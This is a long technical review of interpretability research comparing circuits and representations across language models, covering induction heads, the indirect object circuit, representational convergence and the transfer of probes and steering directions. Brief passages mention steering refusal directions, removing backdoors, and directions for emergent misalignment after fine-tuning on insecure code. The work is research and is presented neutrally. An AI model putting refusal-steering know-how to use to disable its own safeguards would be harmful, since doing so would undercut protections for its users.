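Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Researchers have found them in transformers of many sizes, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 show the same behaviour as GPT-2 XL. The indirect object circuit is a group of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two names comes next. This finding holds only partly in other models. Pythia models have heads with most of the same roles, and Gemma, Llama and Qwen models handle the task at similar points in the sentence and the network. But the heads differ even between GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, and the connections can change with the wording of the prompt.

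### How an induction head works

Suppose a text ends with the tokens "blue lamp tree blue". A good guess for the next token is "lamp", because "lamp" followed "blue" last time. An induction head makes this prediction using the output of a head in an earlier layer.

The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every token, it attends to the token just before and adds information about it to the residual stream. After this step, the stream at "lamp" carries the information that "blue" came before it. When the model reaches the second "blue", the induction head forms a query that matches any key marked as following "blue". With made-up match scores, its attention might look like this:

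| Token | Token before it | Match score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | none | 0 | 1.7% |
| lamp | blue | 4 | 94.8% |
| tree | lamp | 0 | 1.7% |
| blue | tree | 0 | 1.7% |

The head then copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "lamp". The mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on random tokens.

The two heads have to be in different layers. Before any attention, the stream at "lamp" contains only that token and perhaps its position, so a key computed there can't contain information about what came before it. The mechanism also requires a head that can attend exactly one token back. GPT-2 can do this with its position vectors and Llama with rotary embedding, so this difference is no reason to expect induction heads in only one of them.

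### Induction in Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

Trott summarises earlier work by Olsson, Singh and others, who found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar points in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the timing in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, most of which developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The earlier comparison of Pythia with Mamba found a similar circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

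The most direct comparison with newer models comes from *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024), which covers GPT-2 XL, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Luick gave each model 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, shrank one token's starting vector by a few percent, and measured how much the vectors at later tokens changed. If "lamp" follows "blue" in the sequence and the model uses induction, a change to the first "lamp" should affect the second "blue", where the model is about to predict "lamp". That position is 63 tokens after the change, one before "lamp" repeats. By the last layer, the response around the repeat peaked at exactly that position in all three models.

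The models reached this result differently. In early layers, the response peaked at the repeated token itself, 64 places later. The peak moved back one place between about 30 and 60 percent of the way through GPT-2 XL, and between about 60 and 75 percent of the way through Gemma. In Llama, it switched several times in the early layers before settling.

Luick's method adds up the effects of all the components, so it doesn't identify individual heads. In Gemma, feed-forward blocks contributed almost as much to the response as attention did. The experiment shows that newer models behave as induction predicts, but the two-head mechanism may be only part of the explanation.

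Trott suggests that induction heads are so common because they work directly on tokens, and looking up what followed a token last time is an obvious way to predict the next one, as every language model learns to do. Researchers disagree about how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Finding them in a new model therefore doesn't explain how that model learns from examples.

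### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of them.

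To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one connection at a time. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence, but replaces one head's direct contribution to a chosen later component with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" falls, the connection matters. This led Wang and colleagues to 26 heads in seven classes:

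| Class | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | the same information, found by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | a change to the name movers' queries, away from "John" |
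| Name-mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover heads | final "to" | "Mary", if the regular name movers fail | a higher score for "Mary" |

(The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.)

In this circuit, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". This would normally help the model predict "went" again, but here later heads use the result as a signal that "John" has already appeared. We therefore can't fully infer what a head does in a particular task from its usual behaviour.

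The name movers had the clearest function. On average, they gave 59 percent of their attention to the correct name. In a test of their weights, each of the three main heads copied names more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Backup heads make it hard to find such circuits by removing heads. If a researcher disables the regular name movers, the backups take over, so the model's answers change less than the name movers' importance would suggest. The map also covers only attention heads. Disabling any single feed-forward block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them left the model unable to do the task.

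### What counts as the same circuit

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Pythia model has this circuit too. Trott's five kinds of correspondence, introduced earlier, divide this into separate questions:

| Kind of correspondence | Question about the circuit |
|---|---|
| Function | Do some heads copy the name that occurs only once? |
| Position | Are those heads at a similar depth? |
| Time of development | Do they form after a similar amount of training? |
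| Relation to other parts | Do their queries depend on heads that detect the repeated name? |
| Configuration | Do they occupy a similar region of the space of weights? |

Trott treats shared function as the only strict requirement for saying that components in different models correspond, and treats other similarities as further evidence. By this account, induction heads correspond across models in function, relative depth, timing and relation to other heads. The last similarity is partly true by definition, because an induction head has to work with a previous-token head. Trott cites no evidence that induction heads in different models occupy similar regions of weight space.

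The experiment on previous-token heads, described earlier, shows that models can correspond in one of these ways but not in another. The timing of the heads' development was consistent across seeds and model sizes. Trott measured how attention to the previous token grew during training, using sentences from ten English stories, and compared the growth curves between models. The average correlation was 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two models of different sizes.

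The heads' positions were less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest head was usually in one of two adjacent layers, depending on the seed. A researcher who checked only one layer would have missed it in some runs.

The timing also fits the induction mechanism. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appeared in Pythia soon after 2 billion tokens of training, around when the previous-token heads they depend on had formed. Neither experiment tested whether the previous-token heads caused the induction heads to form.

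### Solving the task in newer models

Newer models can solve the task, but this alone doesn't show that they use GPT-2's circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measured how often four models produced the correct name as their next word. They also tested automatic methods for finding circuits. These methods rank the connections between a model's components by importance. The researcher keeps the top-ranked ones, replaces the rest with activations from a different prompt, and compares the model's preference for the right name with its original preference. The table gives the average gap over many circuit sizes, where zero is best, for one of the leading methods and for a random ranking:

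| Model | Correct name produced | Gap, leading method | Gap, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Llama's accuracy is probably low because the test counted any continuation other than the correct name as wrong, not because the model confuses the names. A sentence that reaches "gave a drink to" can also continue with "the" or "her". The 99.3 percent for GPT-2 comes from an easier test, which only compares the two names.

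The method for finding circuits therefore transferred well to the newer models. The finding is harder to test this way, because a low gap shows that the ranking is good but doesn't show what any head does. Mueller and colleagues looked for specific information inside heads in a second set of experiments, but they used only the heads already known from GPT-2 small. They left the choice of heads in the other three models to future work.

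### Heads with the same role

The best evidence for shared roles comes from Pythia, which, unlike GPT-2, uses rotary embedding. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to check the main steps of the circuit in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each step, disabling the expected heads generally produced more than half the effect of disabling every head that could influence the same place. At the final step, it produced over 70 percent.

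Pythia differed from GPT-2 in two details. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, though larger Pythia models did. This may matter little, because induction heads can also detect the repeated name. The second difference is in the effect of heads that lower the score of a word that is already likely and has appeared before. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the correct name and hurt performance slightly, like the negative name movers in the table. In Pythia, both names are already likely at that stage, and the heads lower the score of the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

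The heads in these roles also changed during training. One head in Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model's performance stayed stable. All three steps remained important at every checkpoint tested after the circuit formed. A list of head numbers can therefore go out of date within one training run even when the description of the steps stays correct.

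On this task, larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72. Tigges and colleagues caution that all their models come from one family with the same data and design. They also used only 70 example sentences for this task.

### The same wiring

If two models use the same circuit, matching heads should carry the answer in both. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the five Stanford replications, which differ from one another only in their random seed. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice, so the right answer is "Mary" in one and "John" in the other. At the final token of the first prompt, they replaced the outputs of a few heads with the same heads' outputs from the second. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer.

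The table shows the smallest set of heads that succeeded on more than 90 percent of 2,048 pairs. In each label, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
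| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |

All six models chose the right name at least 98.9 percent of the time, but no two used the same set of heads. OpenAI's model needed three heads, and its best pair succeeded on only 47 percent of prompts. Wang and colleagues had classified all three as S-inhibition heads, which makes sense because the swap needs to change which name the model suppresses.

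The five replications are more similar than their head labels make them look, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Each has one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10, so the heads' approximate depth carries over between these seeds. The number of heads depends on the success rate the researcher requires. At 95 percent, two of the five replications need three heads instead of two. During the second half of one model's training, the number needed at this threshold went from two to three and back, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

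He and colleagues ran the same kind of swap on seven newer instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families. These have between 336 and 1,280 attention heads each. In every model, a set of at most seven heads succeeded on more than 90 percent of prompts:

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 480 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 3 or 4 |
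| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 3 to 5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 3 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 2 to 7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 768 | 2 to 4 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 1,280 | 2 to 4 |

(The ranges arise because the search found a set of the larger size but did not rule out every smaller one.)

A few heads are still enough for at least this last step, even though the work could have been split among more heads in this model. But the test covers only the final token, where GPT-2's circuit also has only some of its 26 heads. The test doesn't show whether the Qwen heads inhibit one name or copy the other.

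### Comparing the information instead of the heads

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the information that heads pass along instead of studying individual heads. In each of six models (GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B), Schiffman searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream at two tokens, the repeated name and the final word. The useful layers were a quarter to half of the way through the network for the repeated name, and 72 to 88 percent of the way through for the final word.

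Together the two sets had between 16 and 143 dimensions, at most 4.8 percent of the stream's width. Keeping only these directions at the two tokens almost perfectly preserved the models' choice of name on sentences and names not used in the search. Removing them reduced the models' accuracy to near chance, and reversing them at either token switched the answer.

This matches the route in GPT-2 small, where some heads detect the repetition at the second "John" and later heads use that information at the final word. Schiffman also fitted a linear map that predicts the state at the final word from the state at the repeated name. When Schiffman altered the state at the repeated name, a model's own map predicted 77 percent of the resulting change at the final word, on average. A map from another model predicted 60 percent after Schiffman aligned the two models' activations, and none of the change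 when the alignment was shuffled.

So the six models share an intermediate result and roughly how it affects the answer. The experiment would look the same even if different heads produced that result in each model. Schiffman argues that the intermediate result, rather than the heads, is the right level of description. Schiffman also notes that researchers traced the heads in GPT-2 small and medium, but their methods have not generalised to larger models. The Pythia results are a partial exception, since they confirm the main head classes in a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

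### Circuits that change with the prompt

A comparison between GPT-2 and Llama assumes that each model has one circuit for the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption in GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote several versions of each task, for example with two or three people, in active or passive sentences, or with letters in place of names. For each version, they took the most important 5 percent of connections as the circuit and checked whether it also worked on a related version.

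They counted a failure only when performance dropped by more than sampling noise. The table shows for how many pairs of versions the circuits worked in both directions, in only one, or in neither. The repeated-sequence task is the one that induction heads solve.

| Model | Indirect object: both / one / neither | Repeated sequence: both / one / neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 / 6 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
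| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 4 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 / 4 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

In all three models, the circuit for each version of the repeated-sequence task also worked on the other two versions, though there were only three versions to compare. For any two versions of the indirect object task, usually only one version's circuit worked on the other. In those cases, one circuit may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap. No pair of indirect object circuits worked both ways in GPT-2 small, so this variation isn't unique to newer models.

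A circuit can also score well when it combines two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama. The circuit they found recovered 92 percent of the model's performance on addition and 70 percent on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored below zero on the box questions. The search had merged parts of two different circuits.

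*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. To find which contributions from earlier components make a head attend where it does, the method removes contributions until the attention disappears. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into groups by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

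The same head can therefore do the same job using different inputs. Head 9.9, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, copied the correct name in both groups. When that name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head responded to a signal that marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, the head relied on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but the signals differ however they are described.

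Translating the prompts had a similar effect. In the multilingual model mGPT, the task used many of the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, though the signals partly depended on the language. Circuits were more alike for more closely related languages in both mGPT and Gemma-2-2B, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

Anyone comparing the circuit in two models should therefore use the same sentences in both and check how much each model's circuit changes between versions of the task. Otherwise, a difference caused by the prompt could be mistaken for a difference between GPT-2 and Llama.

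### Grouped-query attention and single heads

Wang and colleagues point out that earlier components can influence a head through its queries, keys or values. In GPT-2, a researcher can alter any of these for one head alone. Under grouped-query attention, heads share keys and values in groups of four in Llama-3.1-8B and groups of two in Gemma-2-2B.

Suppose two attention heads use the same keys, (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John". Head A has the query (3, 1) and head B has (1, 3). Ignoring the usual scaling, A's scores are 3 for "Mary" and 1 for "John", so it gives "Mary" 88 percent of its attention. Head B gives "John" 88 percent. Swapping the two keys makes both heads switch names, while changing A's query to (1, 3) switches only A.

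| What the researcher changes | Heads affected in GPT-2 small | Heads affected in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A query, attention pattern or head output | one | one |
| A key or value | one | four |

Sharing keys between attention heads matters more for studying induction heads than for studying the last steps of the indirect object circuit. S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, which are separate for each head, so researchers can still test that link one head at a time. Previous-token heads act on the induction heads' keys. In Llama, four heads share each key, so changing one alters the input to all four, and a drop in performance shows only that at least one of them matters.

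A researcher can isolate one head by changing the shared key while holding the other three heads' outputs at their original values. This creates a combination of activations that the model would not produce by itself, but so does most path patching. Comparing heads by their weights requires more care. The matrix that determines where a head attends is the product of its query and key weights, and in Llama four heads share each set of key weights. Some similarity between their matrices is therefore built in and doesn't show that the heads learned similar functions.

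He and colleagues avoid the problem because they swap each head's output, which stays separate under grouped-query attention. Their counts for Qwen2.5 are therefore comparable with those for GPT-2 in this respect. The counts can't show whether sharing keys and values changes which circuits form during training.

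## Directions carried from one model to another

A learned linear map can carry some interpretability tools from one language model to another. In the largest test so far, refusal directions found in one model steered other models about as well as the models' own directions did, as long as the map's training data included harmful and harmless prompts. If this held widely, it would matter less which model researchers used to find such a tool. But the test covered only single directions and only models with at least 1 billion parameters. High similarity between two models' activations is weak evidence that they reason the same way.

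### The convergence hypothesis and its critics

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, even when they differ in design, training data and type of input. They argued that all training data come from the same world, and that a representation that serves many tasks must meet more constraints, so larger and more general models have less room to differ.

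"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that models come to represent inputs in more similar ways as they become more capable. To compare two models, the paper lists the inputs that each model represents most similarly to a given input, then measures how much the lists overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on standard tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more similar to vision models. If the hypothesis is right, GPT-2 should resemble today's models less than they resemble one another, because it is small and weak.

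Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations on the same $n$ prompts, with one row per prompt and the average row subtracted:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other.

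*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores such as CKA rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. For independent random vectors of width $d$, measured on $n$ prompts, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 4,096 dimensions and 800 prompts, that is 0.84. Real activations vary in far fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. Depth can also inflate the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while two 80-layer models offer 6,400.

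Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the prompts to find the score expected by chance. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA then disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances.

In the continuing debate, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures in this comparison also differ in what they compare, and argues that models share structure more than exact geometry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

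### Early attempts to carry directions

Carrying a tool from one model to another tests their similarity more directly, because the tool has to work in the second model. The researcher runs the same prompts through both models and records an activation vector $x$ from the source, where the tool was found, and $y$ from the target. Ridge regression then fits a matrix $W$ and offset $b$ so that $y \approx xW+b$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. A steering direction $\delta$ is a difference between two activation vectors, so the offset cancels and the carried direction is $\delta W$. This method requires training only the map, whereas the shared SAE described earlier required training one dictionary on several models.

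Early results were mixed. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Oozeer and colleagues (2025) carried directions for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained each map between models on data from the task itself.

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own direction for this habit removed code from between 21 and 51 of 115 answers. Random directions of the same length changed at most two answers, except in Gemma, where the result depended on the random seed.

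Syed then carried the directions between models. In 6 of 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction removed code from 13 to 46 answers, but random directions or ones at right angles to it did about as well. The carried directions may therefore have worked only by disturbing the target model, and without these controls the six cases would have looked like successes.

Agarwal (2026) reported that carried directions worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reported success rates across all 20 ordered pairs of five models: 71.0 percent for carried directions, 68.0 percent for the target models' own directions and 65.7 percent for the baseline. The advantage of carried directions was not statistically significant ($p=0.14$). The targets' own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage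 points, so this measure could hardly have shown whether directions become less effective when carried to another model.

### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues transferred three tools between 11 instruction-tuned models, which have 1 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and Phi-3 families. The 11 models form 110 ordered pairs of source and target.

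The first tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The team added it to the target model's residual stream while the model answered harmless prompts, and counted the refusals. The other two tools read activations without changing them. The second was a correctness direction, built from 50 labelled questions and used to pick the most promising of several answers. The team tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The third was a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

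Except for the probe, they measured how much of the effect of the target's own tool the carried tool reproduced:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the result without either tool. If a model refuses 2 percent of harmless prompts by itself, 92 percent with its own direction, and 47 percent with one carried from another model, recovery is 50 percent.

The team varied the data used to fit the map. The general set had 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. The task prompts were unlabelled texts of the kind each tool deals with. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions.

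| Map fitted on | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Accuracy of review probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
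| Ordinary questions, random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

(The targets' own review probes averaged 89.5 percent. A negative recovery means the tool chose answers less accurately than the model did without it.)

Unlike in Syed's experiment, random directions had almost no effect on refusal. None of the controls recovered more than 1 percent, so disturbing the target model can't explain the result. In one example, the team carried a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3.1-70B. With the general map, Llama still answered a harmless request to name three programming jobs. When the map included task prompts, the carried direction made Llama refuse, as Llama's own direction did.

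Differences in model family and size had little effect on how well refusal directions transferred once the map's training data included task prompts. Recovery averaged 102 percent both within and between families. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101 percent in Llama-3.1-70B, and one from the 70B model recovered 96 percent in the 1B model. Figures slightly above 100 percent partly reflect the choice of one steering strength per target; over all strengths, recovery averaged 95 percent. The correctness direction and the review probe also transferred between base and instruction-tuned models.

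With the general map, the target mattered much more. Average refusal recovery ranged from 12 percent in Qwen2.5-7B to 81 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

### What the map may learn from task prompts

Armstrong and colleagues take the success of the refusal direction as evidence that the models share a mechanism for refusal. The result with task prompts is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the map can learn the target model's own refusal direction from those prompts.

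Suppose the source has just one activation, which is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the target's average vectors are (4, 1, 0) for harmful prompts and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones. Without a penalty, the best linear map is

$$y=(1,1,2)+x\,(3,0,-2)$$

Moving the source from 0 to 1 adds (3, 0, −2), which is the difference between the target's two averages and therefore the target's own refusal direction. This source has no refusal mechanism. It only has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, because the map takes the refusal direction from the target.

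The 54 percent result is better evidence of a shared structure because its map was fitted on ordinary questions rather than a collection of harmful instructions. However, even an untrained model might separate harmful from harmless prompts by their vocabulary. The team's random-direction controls don't test this, so carrying over a direction from an untrained source model would be a useful further control.

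Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another also saves no labelling. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to the general data, carried directions recovered on average 102 percent of the effect of the target model's usual direction, which is built from 256 prompts. A direction built in the target model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97 percent.

The correctness direction is more useful to carry, because the source supplies information that is hard to find in the target without labels. On ARC, the main direction of variation among the target's answers, which can be found without labels, did worse than the unaided target. The carried direction helped about as much as 25 labelled questions would. However, the source has to be good enough. Every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86 percent or more on ARC, while results for the two smallest sources ranged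 from −25 to 89 percent across targets.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain the effect of training data with a coverage score, which measures how much of a tool lies in directions along which the map's training data vary. Let $X$ hold the source's activations on those data, with the average subtracted, and let $\delta$ be the tool:

$$c=\frac{\lVert\delta S_\lambda\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad S_\lambda=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X$$

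Suppose the data vary only along the first of two axes and the tool is (3, 4). Without regularisation (as $\lambda$ approaches zero), $S_\lambda$ keeps the first component and drops the second, which leaves (3, 0). The tool has length 5 and the remaining part has length 3, so coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. If the squared variation along the first axis adds up to 9 and $\lambda$ is 1, regularisation shrinks the first component to 9/10 of its value, or 2.7, and coverage falls to 0.54.

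The map has no data on what the second axis corresponds to in the target model. Even if both models had identical activations, so that the target's own direction was also (3, 4), the carried direction would be (3, 0), which is 53 degrees away.

The team proved a general limit on this error. If the two models' activations correspond linearly on the training prompts and the tool's prompts, apart from random noise, then the expected carried tool and the target's own tool differ by an angle $\theta$ with

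$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and is larger when the correspondence shrinks the tool more than other directions. In the example, $\kappa$ is 1 and the limit is 0.8, the sine of 53 degrees. Assuming linearity seems reasonable for these models, because a more flexible nonlinear map predicted activations only slightly better.

Coverage behaved much like a threshold. Refusal directions with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent. Researchers can calculate the score before testing the tool because it requires no labels from the target model.

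Coverage depends on the form of the prompts as well as their topic. The general data included 600 ARC questions without answers, but the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, and its coverage on ARC was only 0.58. Adding unlabelled answers to the data raised it to 0.83.

The same account explains why maps often fail outside their training domain. Maps fitted on one of the nine domains explained 48 percent of the variance in the target's activations on new prompts from that domain. On the other eight domains, they did much worse than predicting the average activation. One map fitted on all nine did almost as well as the specialised maps. Poor coverage may also explain why, in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), directions for common languages transferred better between two Gemma 2 models than directions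 for rare ones. For Bulgarian, steering Gemma-2-2B reached an accuracy of 0.31 with its own direction and 0.01 with one carried over from the 9-billion-parameter model.

The score is less helpful for choosing a source model, because under the general map it didn't predict which pairs of models would work best for refusal. It also doesn't obviously explain Syed's failures, because Syed fitted the maps on the same 115 prompts used to find the directions. Those maps were fitted on far less data, and they connected the models' final layers, where Armstrong and colleagues found that maps fit worse than in the middle layers.

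### Reading a concept and steering with it

A tool that detects a concept may carry over to another model better than one that changes the model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two kinds of tool in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on neutral Wikipedia text.

The two kinds of tool need different maps. A steering direction goes forward from source to target. A probe $w$ calculates a score $w\cdot h_A$ from the source's activation $h_A$, so using it on the target means first translating the target's activation $h_B$ back. If $h_A\approx Mh_B$, leaving out the offset, then

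$$w\cdot h_A\approx w\cdot(Mh_B)=(M^{\top}w)\cdot h_B$$

and $M^{\top}w$ is the carried probe.

For truthfulness and sentiment, probes carried to a target model kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of that model's own probes. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect, less than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. The probes may look better partly because the target models' own probes had nearly perfect scores. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

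These results include Qwen3.5, which has mostly recurrent layers, so a direction can carry over between very different architectures. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps' poorer coverage of the concept texts, since they predicted activations less accurately there than on neutral text.

Steering directions can also work when mapped to much larger models. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that shortens reasoning in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and mapped it to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, where it reduced output length by 30 to 35 percent. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output slightly longer.

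### Similar activations without shared reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that language models process their inputs similarly but reason differently. They compared 14 instruction-tuned models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They treated the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether a model's answer would be correct as that model's point of decision. The average similarity between the models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

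They conclude that findings about how models process input should carry over, but findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't. But it is uncertain how much similarity drops in deep layers. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, and Armstrong and colleagues measured 0.76 at the final layer in a similar range of models. Armstrong and colleagues also successfully carried over correctness directions from three quarters of the way through the network.

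Untrained models had more similar activations than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Model width can inflate CKA, but this can't fully explain the difference, because untrained models also scored higher on the nearest-neighbour measure (0.592 against 0.435), whose chance level with 800 problems is below 0.01. Two models can therefore have similar activations without having learned anything, perhaps because any transformer gives similar vectors to prompts that share many words.

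Usama and Chang then tested whether models use the information they share. Probes trained on one model were right 66 percent of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time. In describing this test, Usama and Chang don't mention a map between the models, though the models' residual streams differ in width.

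Removing the information the probe relied on changed only 1.5 percent of answers. Only five problems were solved by all 14 models, so the test was repeated on problems that at least ten had solved, and 5.5 percent of answers changed. These results suggest that the information has little causal effect, but a probe that predicts success may mainly detect how hard a question is, which a model wouldn't need in order to choose its answer.

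The refusal experiment showed that a carried direction can change behaviour, and these results don't contradict that. They do limit what can be concluded from the correctness direction and the review probe. Armstrong and colleagues never used either to steer a model, so the successful transfers show that the information is present in both models, but not that both models use it.

### Does removing a head matter more in some types of attention?

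Usama and Chang also removed single attention heads from six models, using 30 problems that each model had solved. They report that removing the most important head affected 43 to 63 percent of answers in four models with multi-head attention, the type GPT-2 uses, but only 20 percent in two models with grouped-query attention. They warn that findings from the first type may therefore not hold in the second.

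At least three of the four models have the wrong label. The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes the Qwen2.5 architecture as using grouped-query attention, which rules out both Qwen models. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) lists 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads for the smaller one. Google's report on the first generation, *Gemma* (2024), says that all eight query heads in each layer of the 2-billion-parameter model share one set of keys and values. Only SmolLM2-1.7B might deserve the multi-head label. For comparison, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) lists the heads of Gemma-2-2B, which Usama and Chang labelled correctly:

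| Model | Label used by Usama and Chang | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Answers changed by the most important head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
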